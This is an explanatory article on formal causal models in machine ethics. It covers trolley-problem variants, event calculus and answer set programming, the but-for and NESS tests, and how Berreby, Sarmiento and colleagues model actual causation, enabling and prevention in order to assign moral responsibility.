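# Fluents, events and agent responsibility: formal causal models in machine ethics

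## Why a program that judges actions needs a model of causes

Machine ethics is the part of artificial intelligence that deals with programs that weigh moral considerations, either in choosing their own actions or in assessing someone else's. One approach uses formal logic. The programmer describes a situation in facts and rules and adds a moral principle, and the program derives which actions the principle forbids. Since 2015 a group of researchers in Paris, among them Fiona Berreby, Gauvain Bourgne, Jean-Gabriel Ganascia and Camilo Sarmiento, has argued that such a program also needs an explicit account of what caused what. Applying most moral principles requires establishing who brought about which outcome, and if the program has no model of causes, its programmer has to supply the answer.

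The usual test case is the trolley problem, a family of thought experiments that goes back to a 1967 paper by the philosopher Philippa Foot. *Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming* (Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2015) uses two versions. In *switch*, a train is heading towards five workmen, and an agent can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person walking there. In *push*, there is no switch, but the agent can push an onlooker off a bridge onto the track. The collision will kill the onlooker and stop the train before it reaches the five. Most people accept the first act and reject the second, although each kills one person and saves five.

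There are more versions, and the differences between them can be very small. *Modelling Morality with Prospective Logic*, by Pereira and Saptawijaya, lists six, with the judgments that John Mikhail's research found to be widely shared across populations.

| Case | What the agent can do to save the five | Common judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Bystander (*switch*) | Turn the train onto a side track where a man is standing | Permissible |
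| Footbridge (*push*) | Shove a heavy man off a bridge so that his body stops the train | Impermissible |
| Loop track | Turn the train briefly onto a side loop, where a heavy man's body slows it | Impermissible |
| Man in front | Turn the train briefly onto a side track, where a heavy object slows it; a man is standing in front of the object | Permissible |
| Drop man | Throw a switch that drops a man from a footbridge into the train's path, which stops it | Impermissible |
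| Collapse bridge | Throw a switch that collapses a footbridge into the train's path, which stops it; a man is standing on the bridge | Permissible |

If the agent acts, every one of these stories ends with five people alive and one dead. Loop track and man in front also share the same act, throwing a switch that sends the train down a side track. They differ in what slows the train, which is a man in the first and an object in the second. The doctrine of double effect, which treats harm as a means more strictly than harm as a side effect, depends on causal facts like this one.

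To determine who is responsible for the death in *switch*, a program must represent where the train and the people are, what the switch does to the train, and what a moving train does to a person in its way. It must also link these facts into a causal chain in which the switch changed the route, the route led the train to the man, and the collision killed him.

### Fluents, events, actions and preconditions

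Such descriptions need only a few terms. *The Situation Calculus and Event Calculus Compared* (Kowalski and Sadri, 1994) contains an example that illustrates most of them, in which one person gives an object to another. Suppose Ann gives Ben an umbrella. "Ann has the umbrella" is a *fluent*, a fact that can be true at one time and false at another. The giving is an *event*, something that occurs at a moment and can make fluents true or false. This event makes "Ben has the umbrella" true and "Ann has the umbrella" false. It is also an *action*, since it occurs only if an agent chooses to perform it. And it has a *precondition*, a fluent that must be true for the event to occur, since Ann cannot give away an umbrella she does not have. A true precondition does not make the event occur, because Ann can have the umbrella and not give it away.

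Other events, called *automatic events*, occur once their conditions hold, without anyone choosing them. For example, a train moving on a clear track will reach the next stretch of track. In *switch*, the agent performs a single action at the start, and everything after it, including the collision, is automatic.

Judgments about causes depend on the distinction between fluents and events. Hopkins and Pearl, in *Causality and Counterfactuals in the Situation Calculus*, imagine a man who dies of a heart attack and who would otherwise have been shot dead five minutes later. The heart attack clearly caused the event of his dying, but it is much less clear that it caused the fluent "he is dead" to be true ten minutes later. In the year 3000, it would be strange to give the heart attack as the reason he is dead.

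### Two shortcuts

Many earlier programs for moral reasoning had no mechanism for tracing causes, and their programmers got by with one of two shortcuts.

The first is to write the morally important result into the description of the action. In the programs of Pereira and Saptawijaya, rules like these produce the final outcome of throwing the switch and of shoving the man:

```
end(save_men, ni_kill(N)) <- redirect_train, kill(N).
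end(save_men, i_kill(N))  <- human(X), stop_train(X), kill(N).
```

The arrow means "if" and the commas mean "and". Under the first rule, if the agent redirects the train and N people die, the story ends with the men saved and N people killed, but not intentionally (`ni_kill`). Under the second, if a human being stops the train and N people die, the ending is the same except that the killing is intentional (`i_kill`). A further rule forbids intentional killing.

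These programs give the verdicts that most people give, and they also handle a variant in which there is a heavy rock on the bridge as well. Berreby and colleagues object that the programmer has already made the moral judgement. The program never infers that a killing is intentional, because the rule already labels it that way. Each case also needs its own program, even when two cases share most of their features. And because the programmer states the link between the act and the death, instead of leaving the program to infer it, the program offers no basis for discussing responsibility. Their further claim that nothing in the conditions of the second rule marks the killing as intentional is slightly overstated, since the rule requires that a human being stop the train, which is the feature that makes *push* objectionable. But the programmer still supplies the step from that feature to the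 word "intentional".

A cruder form of the same shortcut makes the deaths direct effects of the actions, so "pull the lever" has the effect "one person dies" and "do nothing" has the effect "five people die". Sarmiento, Inoue and colleagues (2022), in *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics*, point out that this also distorts the moral assessment. If a death is part of the definition of pulling the lever, then pulling it is bad in itself, much as shooting someone is. A principle that forbids acts bad in themselves will then forbid pulling the lever purely because of how the action was written in the notation.

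The second shortcut avoids this problem. The program compares the state of the world before the action with the state at the end and attributes every difference to the agent. This gives the right answer in the plain trolley problem, because nobody else acts. But if a hitman shoots one of the people in the story before the train changes track, the comparison attributes that death to the agent at the switch. Sarmiento and colleagues argue that such errors become unavoidable once other agents can act on the same world, possibly at the same moment, as they normally can outside thought experiments. Comparing who is alive at the start and the end also fails to distinguish loop track from man in front in the table of trolley cases, because both begin with the same people alive and end with the same number dead.

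On this account, both shortcuts lasted because thought experiments have few relevant factors, few possible actions and outcomes that are certain. Sarmiento and colleagues propose describing the dynamics instead, so that the lever affects only the train's movement and the program has to work out how that leads to the death. Berreby and colleagues aimed for the same division in 2015. Their model of the world contains no ethics, and a separate layer holds the moral rules, which a user can change without changing the facts.

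### A cause, the cause, and the person responsible

A general causal claim connects kinds of event, as in "hitting a person on the nose often causes it to bleed". A claim of *actual causation* concerns a particular outcome in a particular case, such as the claim that this blow made this nose bleed. In *The Efficiency Theory of Causation and Responsibility* (1987), the legal scholar Richard Wright describes a causal law as a list of kinds of condition that together are sufficient for a kind of result. On his account, kinds of condition cannot themselves cause anything, and actual causation requires that every condition on the list was present on the occasion, along with the result. The general claim about noses therefore does not settle whether a given blow drew blood, because the blow may have been too weak. A program that assigns responsibility needs general causal knowledge, but it must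 use that knowledge to judge actual causation.

Even a correct judgment of that sort is not yet a judgment of responsibility. Wright's account of tort law, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence, divides a finding of responsibility into three inquiries:

1. Wrongful conduct: did the defendant behave in a way the law condemns, for example intentionally, negligently, or by creating an extreme hazard?
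2. Actual causation: did the wrongful aspect of that conduct contribute to the injury?
3. Proximate cause: is there any principle that frees the defendant from liability even so?

In Wright's view, only the second of these is about causes, and the name of the third is misleading. When people say "the cause", they mean "the responsible cause", the one factor they have picked out of many. His example is the old rhyme in which a kingdom falls, through a series of steps, for want of a horseshoe nail. Calling the missing nail *the* cause of the fall sounds absurd, but denying that it was *a* cause would be just as absurd, since the kingdom would have survived with the nail in place.

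Some disagree with where Wright draws the line. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, lawyers and theorists still dispute whether proximate cause is a matter of policy or of causal fact. One of its examples is whether a man who stabs a woman has caused her death if she then refuses medical treatment on religious grounds, knowing that she will die without it. Sarmiento and colleagues side with Wright and build only the second inquiry into their causal model. To avoid confusing causation with responsibility, they look for a purely factual definition of cause that does not depend on policy choices.

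A person who walks past a drowning child may be responsible for the death without having caused it in the way that someone who pushed the child into the water would have. Berreby and colleagues use this case to argue that a program must also reason about what an agent could have prevented.

### The but-for test and where it fails

The simplest causal test is the *but-for test*, which counts an act as a cause of an outcome if and only if the outcome would not have happened without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it by far the dominant explicit test of factual causation in Anglo-American tort and criminal law. It is appealing because, when we blame people, we care whether their acts made a difference. It is also easy to program, since the program only has to run the story with and without the act and compare the outcomes. Sarmiento and colleagues note that much of the work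 in machine ethics that handles causes relies on this test.

In the standard counterexample to the but-for test, Suzy throws a rock at a bottle and shatters it. Billy was standing by with his own rock and would have shattered the bottle if she had not thrown. Because the bottle would have broken anyway, her throw does not count as a cause under this test. Billy never threw, so the test implies that neither child broke the bottle. Yet Suzy is surely responsible, as Berreby and colleagues remark, whatever Billy was planning.

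This is a case of *preemption*, in which one cause brings about the outcome before a second, sufficient one can. In the version that Hopkins and Pearl use, both children throw with perfect aim, and Suzy's rock arrives first. A program cannot rule Billy out by finding that he did nothing, so it has to establish whose rock hit the bottle.

In other cases, the causes act at the same time. Hopkins and Pearl describe a firing squad in which a captain gives the signal, two riflemen shoot simultaneously and accurately, and the prisoner dies. If either rifleman had held his fire, the other would still have killed the prisoner, so neither shot passes the but-for test. The captain's signal does pass, because without it nobody would have fired. The test therefore counts the signal as a cause of the death, but neither of the shots. Describing the outcome more exactly, for instance as "death at noon",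 does not help, because both bullets arrive at noon. This is *overdetermination*, in which more causes act together than the outcome needed. Wright's term "overdetermined causation" also covers preemption, but separate names are useful because the right answers differ: both riflemen caused the death, whereas only Suzy broke the bottle.

Courts mostly reach these answers in practice, whatever their official definition of causation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that when two culpable defendants each do enough to produce a harm on their own, the law universally holds them liable. When one sufficient act preempts another, liability falls on the first and not on the second. Sarmiento and colleagues stress that such cases are not rare, giving pollution, suicide and economic loss as examples. In *Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes*, Wright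 (2021) objects to the but-for test as an *exclusive* test, which leaves it some use as one sign of causation among others. He replaces it with the NESS test, which looks for a necessary element of a sufficient set of actual conditions. *AUDITA* (2026), which presents a method for tracing bad outcomes among autonomous agents, includes a proof that its measure identifies the same causes as the NESS test on one class of models.

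### Two logics of action, and how to read "not"

To do better than the but-for test, a program needs a record of how one thing led to another. The Paris group drew on two older logics for this. McCarthy and Hayes (1969) set out the first, the *situation calculus*, in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*. They define a situation as the complete state of the universe at an instant. Nobody could write that down in full, so a program works with fluents, which they define as functions of situations: `raining(x, s)` is true if it is raining at place `x` in situation `s`. Another function gives the situation that results when a person performs an action. One of their rules is that if a person at a safe has a key that fits it, the safe is open in the situation that results from opening it with that key. Later versions, including the one in Hopkins and Pearl,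 identify a situation with the sequence of actions that led to it.

Kowalski and Sergot introduced the *event calculus* in *A Logic-based Calculus of Events* (1986) for updating databases and understanding narratives. They replaced global situations with individual events, each of which starts or ends periods during which some fluent holds. In their example, a university hires Mary as a lecturer on 10 May 1970 and promotes her to professor on 1 June 1975, and she leaves on 1 October 1980. From these reports, which can arrive in any order, the program derives that she was a professor on 16 February 1978. If someone later reports that she left in January 1978 and came back in October 1979, the program drops that conclusion.

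The situation calculus was mainly a tool for reasoning about hypothetical actions, and the event calculus for reasoning about what actually happened. Responsibility involves both kinds of reasoning. Kowalski and Sadri proved that simplified versions of the two logics imply each other when a principle of induction is added to the situation calculus, so the choice between them matters less than this difference suggests.

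Berreby and colleagues wrote their event calculus in *answer set programming*, a form of logic programming whose solutions, called answer sets, are sets of facts that satisfy all the rules. A rule's conclusion goes to the left of an arrow and its conditions go to the right. A rule with no conditions is a fact, and a rule with no conclusion is a constraint, which rules out any solution in which all its conditions hold. A programmer can use a constraint to discard every solution that contains an impermissible action.

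The word `not` in a condition needs some care. It does not require a proof that something is false. In Kowalski and Sergot's formulation, "not p" holds if every way of showing p fails. Berreby and colleagues express Billy's readiness to throw with a rule of this kind, and two more rules complete a small program:

```
b_throws <- not s_throws.
shatters <- s_throws.
shatters <- b_throws.
```

These three lines give no way to show that Suzy throws, so `not s_throws` holds, Billy throws, and the only answer set is {`b_throws`, `shatters`}. If we add the fact `s_throws`, the first rule no longer applies, and the only answer set becomes {`s_throws`, `shatters`}. Adding a fact has removed the conclusion `b_throws`. This cannot happen in classical logic, but it is common in everyday and moral reasoning, where a new circumstance can overturn a judgment.

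To check a proposed answer set by hand, one deletes every rule with a `not` condition that the set contradicts, removes all other `not` conditions, and works out what follows from the remaining rules. The proposed set is an answer set if the result is identical to it. For instance, {`s_throws`, `b_throws`, `shatters`} fails once Suzy's throw is a fact, because the first rule is deleted and no other rule yields `b_throws`.

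The same program shows why the but-for test goes wrong. The test compares only whether `shatters` is in the answer set with and without Suzy's throw, and it is in both. The second line of the program produces it in one case and the third line in the other, but an answer set does not record which rule made a fact true. To name Suzy as the cause, a program needs further rules to track the links from events to fluents and from fluents to events.

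## How the model describes the world and moves it forward in time

The event calculus that Berreby and colleagues wrote in 2015 has two parts. The first lists facts about one story, such as where the train is, who is standing on which track, and what a collision does to a person. The second contains thirteen rules for working out from those facts what happens at each moment. The rules don't mention trains or people, so a programmer can model a different story by changing only the facts. Time is a series of whole numbers starting at 0.

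### The facts of the trolley story

The programmer supplies six kinds of fact. `initially(F)` makes the fluent F true at time 0. `effect(E, F)` makes F an effect of the event E, and `precondition(F, E)` makes F a precondition of E. `automatic(E)` marks an event that happens without anyone choosing it, `nonInertial(F)` marks a fluent that lasts for a single moment, and `priority(E1, E2)` puts E1 ahead of E2 when both could occur.

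In the trolley story, both the main track and the side track consist of numbered sections. At time 0 the train is on main section 0, the five workmen are on main section 4, one person is on side section 3, and an onlooker is on the bridge. Everyone is alive. *Switch* and *push* share this one world, which has four types of event:

| Event | Kind | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| `switch` | Action | The train is on main section 0 | The train is on side section 0 and no longer on main section 0 |
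| `push(G, B)` | Action | Group G is on the bridge | G is on track section B |
| `run(train, B)` | Automatic | The train is on section B | The train is on the next section of the same track |
| `crash(G, B)` | Automatic | The train and group G are both on section B | G is not alive, and the train is no longer on B |

Neither action directly causes a death, since only the collision does that. If actions were the only events in the model, the programmer would have to make death an effect of pulling the lever, or add an agent who keeps driving the train forward. With automatic events, the train moves by itself, and a collision follows whenever the train and a group are on the same section of track, however they got there. The same description of a collision therefore covers the workmen, the man on the side track and the onlooker, and a programmer can create new dilemmas by moving people around.

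Berreby and colleagues count automatic events among their contributions, though closely related ideas exist. Sarmiento and colleagues compare automatic events to the "triggered axioms" in Erik Mueller's version of the event calculus and to the events of PDDL+, a language for describing planning problems.

### How fluents change

Seven of the thirteen rules deal with fluents. In words, for any time T:

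1. An event *initiates* a fluent at T if it occurs at T and has that fluent among its effects.
2. An event *terminates* a fluent at T if it occurs at T and has the fluent's negation among its effects.
3. A fluent is *clipped* at T if some event terminates it at T.
4. A fluent holds at time 0 if the facts list it as initially true.
5. A fluent holds at T+1 if some event initiates it at T.
6. A fluent that holds at T also holds at T+1, unless it is clipped at T or non-inertial.
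7. The negation of a fluent holds at T if the program cannot show that the fluent itself does.

The first two rules apply general knowledge to particular events. It is an `effect` that a crash on main section 4 kills the people there, even in a story where no such crash occurs. Only a crash that occurs terminates the fluent that they are alive, and it does so at a particular time. The third rule drops the event's name and keeps only the fact that something terminated the fluent at that time.

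The fifth rule makes every change take one step, so if the agent throws the switch at time 0, the train is on the side track at time 1.

The sixth rule, the rule of inertia, addresses the *frame problem*, an old difficulty in artificial intelligence about how to state in logic what an action does not change. The fact that the switch moves the train does not logically imply that the onlooker is still on the bridge afterwards. The programmer could add an axiom for each such non-effect, but most actions leave most properties unchanged, so a world with M actions and N properties needs almost M × N of these axioms, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*.

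Even the trolley world would need a lot of them. With five main sections, four side sections and three groups of people, it has 42 fluents and 64 events once every combination is written out. That makes 2,688 pairs of an event and a fluent, and in only about 90 of them does the event change the fluent. The rule of inertia covers the other 2,600 or so in one line of the program:

```
holds(P, T+1) <- holds(P, T), not clipped(P, T), not nonInertial(P).
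```

Here P is any fluent, and it persists by default unless the program can show that an event has ended it.

Some fluents should not persist. Berreby and colleagues make the train's position non-inertial because a moving train stays on each section for only one time point. They therefore don't need to state that `run` removes the train from the section it leaves, but the train disappears from the model if nothing moves it on. The published declaration mistakenly names the fluent `trainOn(B)`, whereas every other line uses `on(train, B)`. As written, it would leave the train's position inertial, and the model would still place the train on every section it had passed. The published output doesn't show this, so the program they ran must have used the right name.

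Because of the last rule, every fluent has a definite value at every moment, so the model cannot represent unknown values. If the programmer forgets to say that someone is alive at the start, the model treats that person as dead.

### How events occur

The other six rules decide which events take place:

1. A precondition of an event is *missing* at T if the program cannot show that it holds at T.
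2. An event is *incomplete* at T if at least one of its preconditions is missing.
3. An event is *possible* at T if the program cannot show that it is incomplete.
4. One event *overtakes* another at T if both are possible and the first has priority over the second.
5. An automatic event occurs at T if it is possible and no other event overtakes it.
6. No event may occur at a time when it is not possible.

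The first three rules check indirectly that all of an event's preconditions hold. The program searches for a precondition that fails, and if it finds none, the event is possible. The rules are written this way because events have different numbers of preconditions, so no fixed list would fit them all.

In the trolley story, `crash` has priority over `run` on the same section, and the outcome of *push* depends on this. When the train reaches the onlooker on main section 2, the preconditions for `run` are still true. If the train both hit him and ran on, it would reach the workmen two steps later, and pushing him would save nobody. *A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles* (Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2017) leaves priorities out of the event rules. This is harmless in its medical example, where no two events compete, but with the trolley facts the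 train would hit the onlooker and still reach the workmen.

No rule makes an action occur, because that is up to the agent. The 2015 program offers the choice in a separate line:

```
1 {occurs(push(group3, main(2)), T), occurs(switch, T)} 1 <- T = 0.
```

The two 1s are the minimum and maximum number of actions, so exactly one of the two actions occurs at time 0. `group3` is the onlooker. The solver builds one candidate answer set for each action, and the last of the thirteen rules, a constraint, would discard a candidate in which the action's preconditions failed. The options don't include doing nothing, which is the alternative people usually have in mind when they discuss the trolley problem.

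Once the agent has chosen, the fluents at time T determine which automatic events occur at T, and the events at T determine the fluents at T+1, so each choice has only one possible outcome. Berreby and colleagues acknowledge that the 2015 version hardly needs answer set programming and would run in other logic programming systems, but they chose it with later extensions in mind.

### The switch case, step by step

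An appendix to the 2015 paper gives the answer set for each action. It lists the events and the changes they make, from which the train's position at each time follows:

| Time | Where the train is | Events that occur | Possible automatic events that do not occur |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Main 0 | `switch`; `run` from main 0 | |
| 1 | Side 0 **and** main 1 | `run` from side 0 | `run` from main 1 |
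| 2 | Side 1 | `run` from side 1 | |
| 3 | Side 2 | `run` from side 2 | |
| 4 | Side 3 | `crash` with the person on side 3 | `run` from side 3 |
| 5 | Nowhere | | |

As expected, the train hits the person on the side track at time 4, and the five workmen survive. After the crash the train has no position, which is how the model represents a stopped train.

At time 1, though, the train is in two places. At time 0 it is on main section 0, which is the only precondition both for throwing the switch and for the train continuing along the main track, so both events occur. The switch puts the train on side section 0, and the train's own motion puts it on main section 1. Throwing the switch also removes the train from main section 0, but too late to prevent the other event, which occurs at the same time.

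The second train lasts for one step. According to the appendix, another event overtakes `run` from main section 1 at time 1, so this train goes no further, and its position stops holding because that fluent is non-inertial. But the only priority the published rules contain is `crash` over `run`, and there is nobody on either section for the train to hit. The program must have contained another priority that the paper omits, most likely one that puts running on the side track ahead of running on the main track. Under the published rules alone, both trains would continue, and at time 4 one would reach main section 4 and the other side section 3. All six people would die, and the program could not derive that the switch had prevented the collision with the workmen.

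The obvious repairs do not work in the 2015 rules. If the programmer also has the switch make "the train is on main section 1" false, the train still ends up there, because the fifth fluent rule makes a fluent true whenever an event initiates it, even if another event terminates it at the same time.

Giving the switch priority over the train's motion solves the problem in *switch* but gives the wrong result in *push*. In the 2015 model, an action counts as possible whenever its preconditions hold, whether or not the agent performs it. The switch is therefore still possible while the agent pushes the onlooker, and it still overrides the train's motion. The train never leaves main section 0 and its position lapses, so at time 1 it has no position and pushing the onlooker off the bridge hurts no one.

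*Event-Based and Scenario-Based Causality for Computational Ethics* (Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2018) revises the rules to remove this obstacle. It separates whether an event is *complete* from whether it is possible, which the 2015 rules had merged. An event is complete when all its preconditions hold. An automatic event is possible as soon as it is complete, but an action is possible only if it is complete and an agent performs it. Under these rules, an unused switch cannot hold up a train, so giving the switch priority works in both dilemmas. The agent's choice has its own predicate, `performs`, which has no preconditions. Berreby and colleagues say it represents the agent's "free will".

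The double position leaves the published result unchanged only because nobody is standing on main section 1. Berreby and colleagues write that they arbitrarily chose the sections where people stand. If they had put the workmen on main section 1, the train would have hit them at time 1 despite the switch, then killed the person on the side track at time 4, unless some other unpublished priority prevented it. Throwing the switch would then have killed one person without saving the workmen, because of a detail that ought to make no moral difference.

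The push case has a similar flaw. `push` puts the onlooker on the track but does not take him off the bridge, so by inertia he is in both places from time 1 onwards. This also happens to be harmless, because nothing later depends on whether he is on the bridge.

In both cases the program applied its rules correctly to a faulty description, and the faults are easy to miss because the verdicts look right. The programmer knows that a thing can be in only one place at a time, but nobody told the program. One more constraint would have done so:

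```
<- holds(on(X, A), T), holds(on(X, B), T), A != B.
```

With this line added, the solver would reject both candidates and return no answer set, which a programmer would notice. Berreby and colleagues wanted to shift moral reasoning from the programmer to the program, and they largely did. The programmer must still describe the world correctly, and an error in that description can change who lives and who dies in the story, and therefore the moral verdict.

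### Several events at once

The 2015 calculus is meant to have at most one automatic event at each time. Sarmiento and colleagues needed a language in which any number of events can occur together, including the actions of several agents. The simpler existing languages for describing actions did not allow simultaneous events, and the languages that did were built around actions with uncertain results or with duration. The researchers therefore designed their own language, which falls between the deterministic part of the planning language PDDL and its extension PDDL+.

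Their main example is about pollution. A village gets its drinking water from a river that flows out of a lake, and the plant that purifies the water fails once pollution in the lake reaches a threshold. Two factories discharge waste water into the lake. One makes loudspeakers and the other makes life-saving medicines. The medicine factory's waste normally goes through a treatment plant first, but that plant is out of order. Either factory's waste is then enough to leave the village without water. The model has these events:

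| Event | Kind | Condition | Effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make speakers | Action | None | Jobs; speaker waste |
| Make medicines | Action | None | Medicine; medicine waste |
| Discharge | Automatic | Speaker waste, **or** medicine waste while the treatment plant is out of order | Lake over the threshold |
| Water plant fault | Automatic | Lake over the threshold | Village without water |

The "or" is new. In the earlier calculus, an event's preconditions form a list, and all of them must hold, so the programmer would have had to write two separate discharge events. Effects are still plain lists, with no "or" and no "if". When an action has a result only in some circumstances, the programmer describes that result as an automatic event. For example, Sarmiento and colleagues imagine someone who presses a light switch, overheats a defective circuit and starts a fire. Pressing a light switch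 doesn't generally start a fire, so the fire is a separate event, which occurs when someone presses the switch and the circuit is defective.

A state in this language is a set of *literals*, each of which is a fluent or its negation. The set must be *coherent*, meaning it never contains both a fluent and its negation, and *complete*, meaning it contains one or the other for every fluent. A coherent set that leaves out some fluents is called a *partial state*, and is useful for picking out the few facts that matter to an outcome. All fluents are inertial, meaning they keep their value until an event changes it, so the modeller of a trolley case would have to specify that the train leaves one section when it enters the next.

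Checking a state for coherence would not have revealed that the train was in two places at once. The fluents "the train is on side section 0" and "the train is on main section 1" are not negations of each other, so a coherent state can contain both.

### Triggering conditions and priorities

For each event, the language distinguishes preconditions from *triggering conditions*, which are enough to make the event occur. For an automatic event, the two are the same. For an action, the triggering conditions include the preconditions and the agent's decision to act, or some manipulation by another agent. This distinction later separates causing an event from enabling it.

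The formal definition fits automatic events better than actions. It requires triggering conditions to be formulas about fluents, so strictly speaking a decision would have to be a fluent too, and the pollution model has no such fluent. The program avoids this problem by taking decisions as input, in a list of facts of the form `performs(action, time)` called the scenario.

Given a scenario, a sequence of events is *valid* if it passes three tests at every time:

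1. The preconditions of every event that occurs are true.
2. No two events occur together if one has priority over the other.
3. Every event whose triggering conditions are true occurs, unless an event with priority over it occurs.

The trace is the valid sequence that contains exactly the actions in the scenario, along with the states that sequence produces. If a triggered automatic event outranks an action in the scenario, no sequence passes all three tests. The program is less strict than the definition in this case, because it drops the action and continues.

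Priorities are meant for events that *interfere*, meaning that their combined effects include both a fluent and its negation. By this definition, throwing the switch and continuing along the main track do not interfere, since their effects concern different positions. The programmer still has to notice that they are incompatible and add a priority. The second and third tests then give the right result, which is that the train continues along the main track unless someone throws the switch.

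### Actual effects

An event may occur without changing everything it could have changed. If someone presses a switch to turn on a light that is already on, Sarmiento and colleagues want the trace to record the press, but not to credit it with the light. They therefore define the *actual effects* of a set of events E in a state S as those effects that were not already true:

```
actualEff(E, S) = { l : l is an effect of some event in E, and l is not in S }
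```

The next state is the old one with the actual effects added and their opposites removed.

This definition gives an arbitrary result if the programmer forgets to set a priority. Suppose two people operate a lamp at the same moment, one to turn it on and the other to turn it off. Only the effect that differs from the lamp's current state counts as new, so the lamp always switches. The 2015 rules also give an arbitrary result. The lamp would always end up on, because initiating a fluent takes precedence over terminating it.

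Actual effects prove their worth when both factories start production at time 0:

| Time | Fluents that are true | Events | Actual effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Treatment plant out of order | Make speakers; make medicines | Jobs; medicine; both kinds of waste |
| 1 | The same, plus jobs, medicine and both kinds of waste | Discharge | Lake over the threshold |
| 2 | The same, plus lake over the threshold | Discharge; water plant fault | Village without water |
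| 3 | The same, plus village without water | Discharge; water plant fault | None |

When Sarmiento and colleagues write out this trace, they list only the fault at time 2. But by their third test, the discharge must also occur again then and at every later time, because the waste is still there and nothing stops the event. These repetitions change nothing, since the lake is already over the threshold and a repeated discharge has no actual effects. Without the definition of actual effects, the discharge at time 2 would look like a new source of pollution.

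Suppose instead that the speaker factory starts at time 0 and the medicine factory at time 1. The medicine waste exists from time 2, but by then the speaker waste has pushed the lake over the threshold. Later discharges change nothing in the model, so the trace shows that the speaker factory polluted the lake first. It doesn't show how much pollution there is. In the story, the second discharge raises the pollution to twice the threshold, but the model only has a fluent for whether the lake is over the threshold. If the cost of cleaning the lake mattered to the moral assessment, the programmer would need more fluents.

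### Events before the story begins

The treatment plant is out of order at time 0, and nothing in the model broke it. In the 2015 calculus, facts like this are simply true from the start. Sarmiento and colleagues give each one an origin by adding a time −1, at which the state is empty. For every literal `l` in the initial state, a placeholder event `ini_l` occurs at time −1, and its only effect is `l`. Together, these events produce the state at time 0. Negative facts get placeholders too, so one event accounts for the broken treatment plant and another for the village not yet being without water.

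A placeholder stands for whatever happened before the story, such as years of poor maintenance or a power cut the previous week, without specifying which. Because of the placeholders, every literal that is true at any time in a trace has at least one event that made it true. A program that works backwards from the dry taps in the village will therefore always arrive at an event, even if it is only the one labelled `ini`.

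## Tracing what an action causes, enables and prevents

The trace of a story records what happened at each moment, but not what led to what. When the train hits the man in *switch*, someone has thrown a switch and an onlooker is standing on a bridge, but only the first is connected to his death. Berreby and colleagues find such connections using the effects and preconditions that the programmer has already supplied for each event.

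### Links and chains

Their 2015 model has two basic links. An event causes a fluent if the fluent is one of its effects and holds at the next time point. A fluent causes an event if it is one of the event's preconditions and the event occurs while the fluent holds. The program records each link as `consequence(X, Y)`, meaning that Y is a consequence of X, and a third rule joins links into chains:

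```
consequence(X, Z) <- consequence(X, Y), consequence(Y, Z).
```

X, Y and Z can each be an event or a fluent. Two more rules make everything that holds or occurs a consequence of itself, which simplifies later rules about chains.

In *switch*, throwing the switch puts the train on side section 0, which is a precondition for the train to keep moving. The chain continues in this way to the crash on side section 3, which makes "the man is alive" false. The third rule combines the chain's nine links, so the man's death is a consequence of throwing the switch.

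These rules use only what happened in one story, so they avoid the but-for test's mistake about Suzy and Billy. If Suzy throws her rock, a causal chain connects her throw to the broken bottle, whatever Billy would have done if she hadn't. If both throw and her rock arrives first, the programmer can make an intact bottle a precondition for a rock to shatter it. Billy's rock then shatters nothing, so his chain doesn't reach the broken bottle.

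Preconditions count as causes even if nobody normally mentions them. The man's presence on side section 3 causes the crash just as the train's presence does. In their 2018 paper, Berreby and colleagues discuss a driver, Caitlyn, who speeds and has an accident. Caitlyn, the car's horsepower or the existence of a road could each be called the cause. They count all three, since each played some part, and then look for finer distinctions among causes.

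The 2015 rules do not distinguish between automatic events and people's choices. If a fluent is a precondition of an action and someone performs that action, the rules treat the action as a consequence of the fluent. This causes no problems in the trolley program, where a single agent acts only once, at the start, but it matters when a second person can act.

### Four relations

Suppose John tells Pat where Sam is, and Pat goes there and harms Sam. Under the 2015 rules, the harm is a consequence of what John said. The 2018 rules describe John's part differently, because Pat could have decided to leave Sam alone. They divide causal relations by whether the later event occurred, and by whether it is an automatic event or a choice:

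| | The later event is automatic | The later event is someone's choice |
|---|---|---|
| It occurred | *causes* | *enables* |
| It did not occur | *prevents* | *excludes* |

John enables Pat's attack, and Pat's attack causes the harm. Berreby and colleagues distinguish enabling from causing for a moral reason. They hold that people may be fully responsible for their own actions and for the automatic events they cause, but cannot be fully causally responsible for what others choose to do. A "choice" here means either performing an action or not performing it when it was possible.

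Which relation applies depends only on the later event. The earlier event can be of any kind, so a storm that blows down a fence can enable a burglary, and so can a person who leaves a gate open. Sarmiento and colleagues say this paper and another 2018 paper, by Batusov and Soutchanski, are the first they know of to define actual causation in languages for describing actions.

An agent can also enable an action that another agent then decides not to take. If donors fund a charity and it fails to hand out medical supplies, they have enabled its failure to act. The donors keep the credit for their goodwill, and the charity deserves more blame than it would have without the money. Likewise, someone who knowingly hands an alcoholic a cocktail is still to blame if the alcoholic refuses it.

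Of the four relations, only *causes* is *transitive*. If one event causes an automatic event, the first event has the same relation to a third event as the automatic event does. For example, if a lightning strike causes a power cut and the power cut enables a burglary, the lightning strike also enables the burglary.

Enabling does not pass along a chain in this way. John enables the attack and the attack causes the harm, but the program derives no relation between John and the harm. Berreby and colleagues leave out such a rule because any version of it would commit them to a philosophical position. They ask, for example, whether an event that enables an action also prevents what the action prevents, or whether this relation needs its own concept, such as "enabling to prevent".

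### Whether helping is causing

Leaving John unconnected to the harm is also a position, one that legal philosophers have debated for decades. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued in *Causation in the Law* (1959) that a choice can break a causal chain. They held that only free, informed and voluntary human acts and abnormal coincidences of natural events deserve to be called causes. When either comes between an earlier act and an outcome, the earlier act becomes a background condition. On this account, John's tip is a background condition if Pat attacks freely. Summers, in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, finds that experimental psychology supports both of their main principles, which he calls abnormality and choice.

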